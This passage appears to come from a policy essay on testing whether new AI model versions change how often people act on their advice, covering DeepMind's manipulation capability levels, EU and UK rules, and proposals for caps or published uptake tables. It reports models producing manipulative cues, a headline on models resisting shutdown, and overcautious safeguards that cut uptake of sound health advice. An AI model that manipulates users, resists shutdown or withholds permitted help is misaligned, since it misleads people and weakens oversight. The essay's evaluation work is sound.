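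Low influence can be a bad target too, since the easiest way to achieve it may be to hedge every answer. Hewitt and colleagues discuss a related problem with using deliberative polls as a standard. A model might move views in a different direction from the poll because it gave people useful information that the poll's participants didn't have, and it would be wrong to penalize the model for that. They recommend investigating large differences one at a time, and are especially concerned about those that benefit the model's developer. The same approach would work for advice. If a new version made people more likely to buy the developer's products, this would deserve an investigation even if overall uptake hadn't changed.

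The most serious objection is that pressure to reduce influence could make people less likely to follow sound health advice. Suppose 1,000 people ask a model health questions, and 900 get right answers. If a more cautious version of the model lowers the share who follow its advice from 75% to 70%, for right and wrong advice alike, 45 fewer people follow right advice and 5 fewer follow wrong advice. The change is worthwhile only if following wrong advice does more than nine times as much harm as following right advice does good. That may be true of advice about drug doses, but probably not of advice about sore throats.

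In the trials of Gemini 3 Pro, people found the model less knowledgeable, helpful and engaging on health than on policy or finance, and more repetitive. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that its built-in health safeguards may have made the conversations less dynamic. Similar safeguards might make people less likely to follow good medical advice, but the trials couldn't test this because the supplements were fictional and neither choice was correct.

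A developer can track influence without having to reduce it. If it measured how often users act on right advice and on wrong advice separately, it could tell whether a more cautious version of the model had lost more benefit than the harm it prevented.

Trials are slow and expensive, but the delay matters more than the money. A developer could reduce the problem by giving a new version of the model to a small share of users while waiting for the results.

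### What companies and governments track now

On September 22, 2025, Google DeepMind (2025) added a "critical capability level" for harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework, which sets out how the company assesses and manages severe risks from its models. A model that reaches such a level could pose a heightened risk of severe harm if the company took no precautions. A representative told Axios that the company had developed new evaluations that include human participants (*Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown*, 2025).

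Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), version 3.1, published on April 17, includes a capability level for models that can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in high-stakes contexts, in a way that could reasonably lead to severe harm. The company still calls this level exploratory. The framework treats the risk as one of misuse, meaning that somebody deliberately uses the model to cause harm.

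Version 3.1 also added lower levels for significant but less severe risks. These cover chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, and models that might undermine human control, but not manipulation. The framework might not cover a new model version that led a million people to make slightly worse decisions about money, because nobody would be misusing the model and each person's loss would be small.

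The rules for retesting could also miss a change in a model's manner. The company assesses each new frontier model before its first external release. It repeats the full assessment for a later version only if that version has meaningful new capabilities or materially better performance, and if the change could undermine the reasons for considering the model's risks acceptable. To judge this, the company considers features such as the model's size and its scores on general capability benchmarks.

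A change in tone may not show up in those scores. It didn't for most of the models that Ibrahim and colleagues trained to be warmer. Google DeepMind may also run lighter versions of its risk tests, which could catch such a change if they included manipulation. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside review of the framework, concludes that it still relies on internal judgment with limited external accountability.

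In November 2025, Google reported that Gemini 3 Pro had not reached the level for harmful manipulation, and was not close to the "alert threshold" meant to give warning before a model reaches that level. Outside testers also sent the model about 75,000 prompts on subjects such as extremism and harm to democracy, and found a low rate of overtly harmful responses. This test did not measure how the responses affect people.

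Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) has about 15 pages on harmful manipulation, compared with about three in the Gemini 3 Pro report. It includes a section on independent external testing and still classifies manipulation as misuse. xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (April 7, 2026) also covers harmful manipulation, along with cybersecurity and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks.

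Laws on manipulation focus on its results. According to Akbulut and colleagues, Article 5 of the EU AI Act prohibits AI practices that use subliminal techniques or exploit people's vulnerabilities only if they cause, or are likely to cause, significant harm. By that description, Article 5 doesn't cover an honest mistake about a pension, however many people act on it. The EU's voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose AI defines harmful manipulation mainly by its outcomes. Hewitt and colleagues cite a 2025 US executive order on "woke AI" in the federal government as another sign that a model's influence on users' views has legal consequences.

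The UK AI Security Institute's *Our Research Agenda* lists human influence among six risk areas and defines it as the risk that people use AI to "manipulate, persuade, deceive, or imperceptibly influence humans". The institute's work on human influence also covers more ordinary uses of chatbots. Its website describes a 2024 study of whether people want AI to be more human-like and a 2025 study of whether chatbots inform or misinform voters. The institute's researchers also ran the UK advice trial.

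### Whether anyone tests ordinary advice

The table compares Google DeepMind's tests for manipulation with the closest existing studies of ordinary advice.

| Study | Model's task | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro, tests with people | Persuade people, with manipulative tactics available | Views, donations and willingness to sign a petition |
| Gemini 3 Pro, control test with simulated users | Help the user reach a decision | Manipulative cues |
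| Google DeepMind's five-day trial | Discuss relationships | Intention to act on the advice |
| Anthropic's farming experiment | Help analyze data, while favoring a randomly chosen option | Decisions |
| UK advice trial | Discuss a personal problem | Reported action after two to three weeks |

In Google DeepMind's release testing, the control test with simulated users most resembles ordinary advice. Even when told only to help, Gemini 3 Pro produced manipulative cues more often than Gemini 2.5 Pro did. Google DeepMind saw no evidence that the extra cues made the model better at changing people's minds. But in its study with people, the chatbot was always told to persuade, so the study can't show whether the cues affect people who ask for help.

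The farming and relationship studies show that developers can measure how people respond to a model's advice. But both were research projects, and neither compared successive versions of a model. The UK trial comes closest to measuring what people do after getting advice, but a government body ran it and it tested only one model. No developer seems to have published a routine test of whether a new version makes people more likely to act on ordinary advice.

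### Three proposals

Suppose a developer is choosing among three models to replace its current one, and each gives right advice 85% of the time. The table shows how many percentage points each model's advice adds to the share of people who take the recommended step, compared with no conversation. The average weights the effect of right advice at 85% and the effect of wrong advice at 15%.

| Version | Right advice | Wrong advice | Average | Gap |
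|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current model | 30 | 20 | 28.5 | 10 |
| Candidate A | 40 | 10 | 35.5 | 30 |
| Candidate B | 20 | 25 | 20.8 | −5 |
| Candidate C | 45 | 30 | 42.8 | 15 |

One proposal is to cap influence. A cap of 30 points on average influence would reject candidate A, which is better than the current model on both counts, and accept candidate B, which is worse on both. And in a trial with 1,700 people per group, the current model would appear to exceed the cap by chance about one time in six.

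A cap makes more sense for tests in which the model is told to manipulate people, because that kind of influence should be low. Google DeepMind's critical capability level is somewhat like a cap, although reaching it leads to further precautions and doesn't automatically block a release.

Another proposal would require influence to track accuracy, for example by not letting the gap shrink between how often users act on right advice and how often they act on wrong advice. Candidate A would pass and candidate B would fail, as they should. Candidate C would also pass, although it makes users more likely to act on wrong advice. Compared with the current model, C would lead about 13 more users in every 100 to act on right advice and 1.5 more to act on wrong advice. That is an improvement unless acting on wrong advice does more than 8.5 times as much harm as acting on right advice does good. The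 harm may be that large on high-stakes subjects, so a rule for those subjects should also limit the influence of wrong advice.

The main weakness of this proposal is that it needs known correct answers. It could work for advice on investment fees or well-established medical guidance, but not for advice on whether to leave a partner. Deliberative polls can't supply the missing answers, because those Hewitt and colleagues used cover public policy, and the researchers warn that the polls' results can go out of date within a few years.

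The last proposal is to publish changes between versions without setting a threshold. An entry might report that uptake of correct health advice rose by 3 points (95% interval 0 to 6) and uptake of incorrect advice by 8 points (2 to 14). Readers could see that the new version was probably worse in one respect, and outside researchers could try to find out why.

*Revisiting Frontier LLMs’ Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics* compares how often models try to persuade people on extreme topics, and reports that GPT and Claude improved while Gemini got worse. Such comparisons can embarrass a company into fixing a problem, but this one doesn't measure how the attempts affect people.

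Publishing results doesn't force a developer to fix anything, and a developer could choose tests that make its model look good. It would help if each developer chose the tasks before training a new version, used the same ones for several releases, and published the results even when they showed no detectable change. An outside body such as the AI Security Institute could run some of the trials.

Publication is the best of the three proposals to start with, because nobody yet knows how much uptake normally varies between versions, so any threshold would be a guess. After several releases, developers could use the results to set a requirement for subjects with clear right answers. For relationships and careers, they could keep publishing uptake along with any change in what the model recommends, since people may follow a new version more often only because its advice is easier to carry out.
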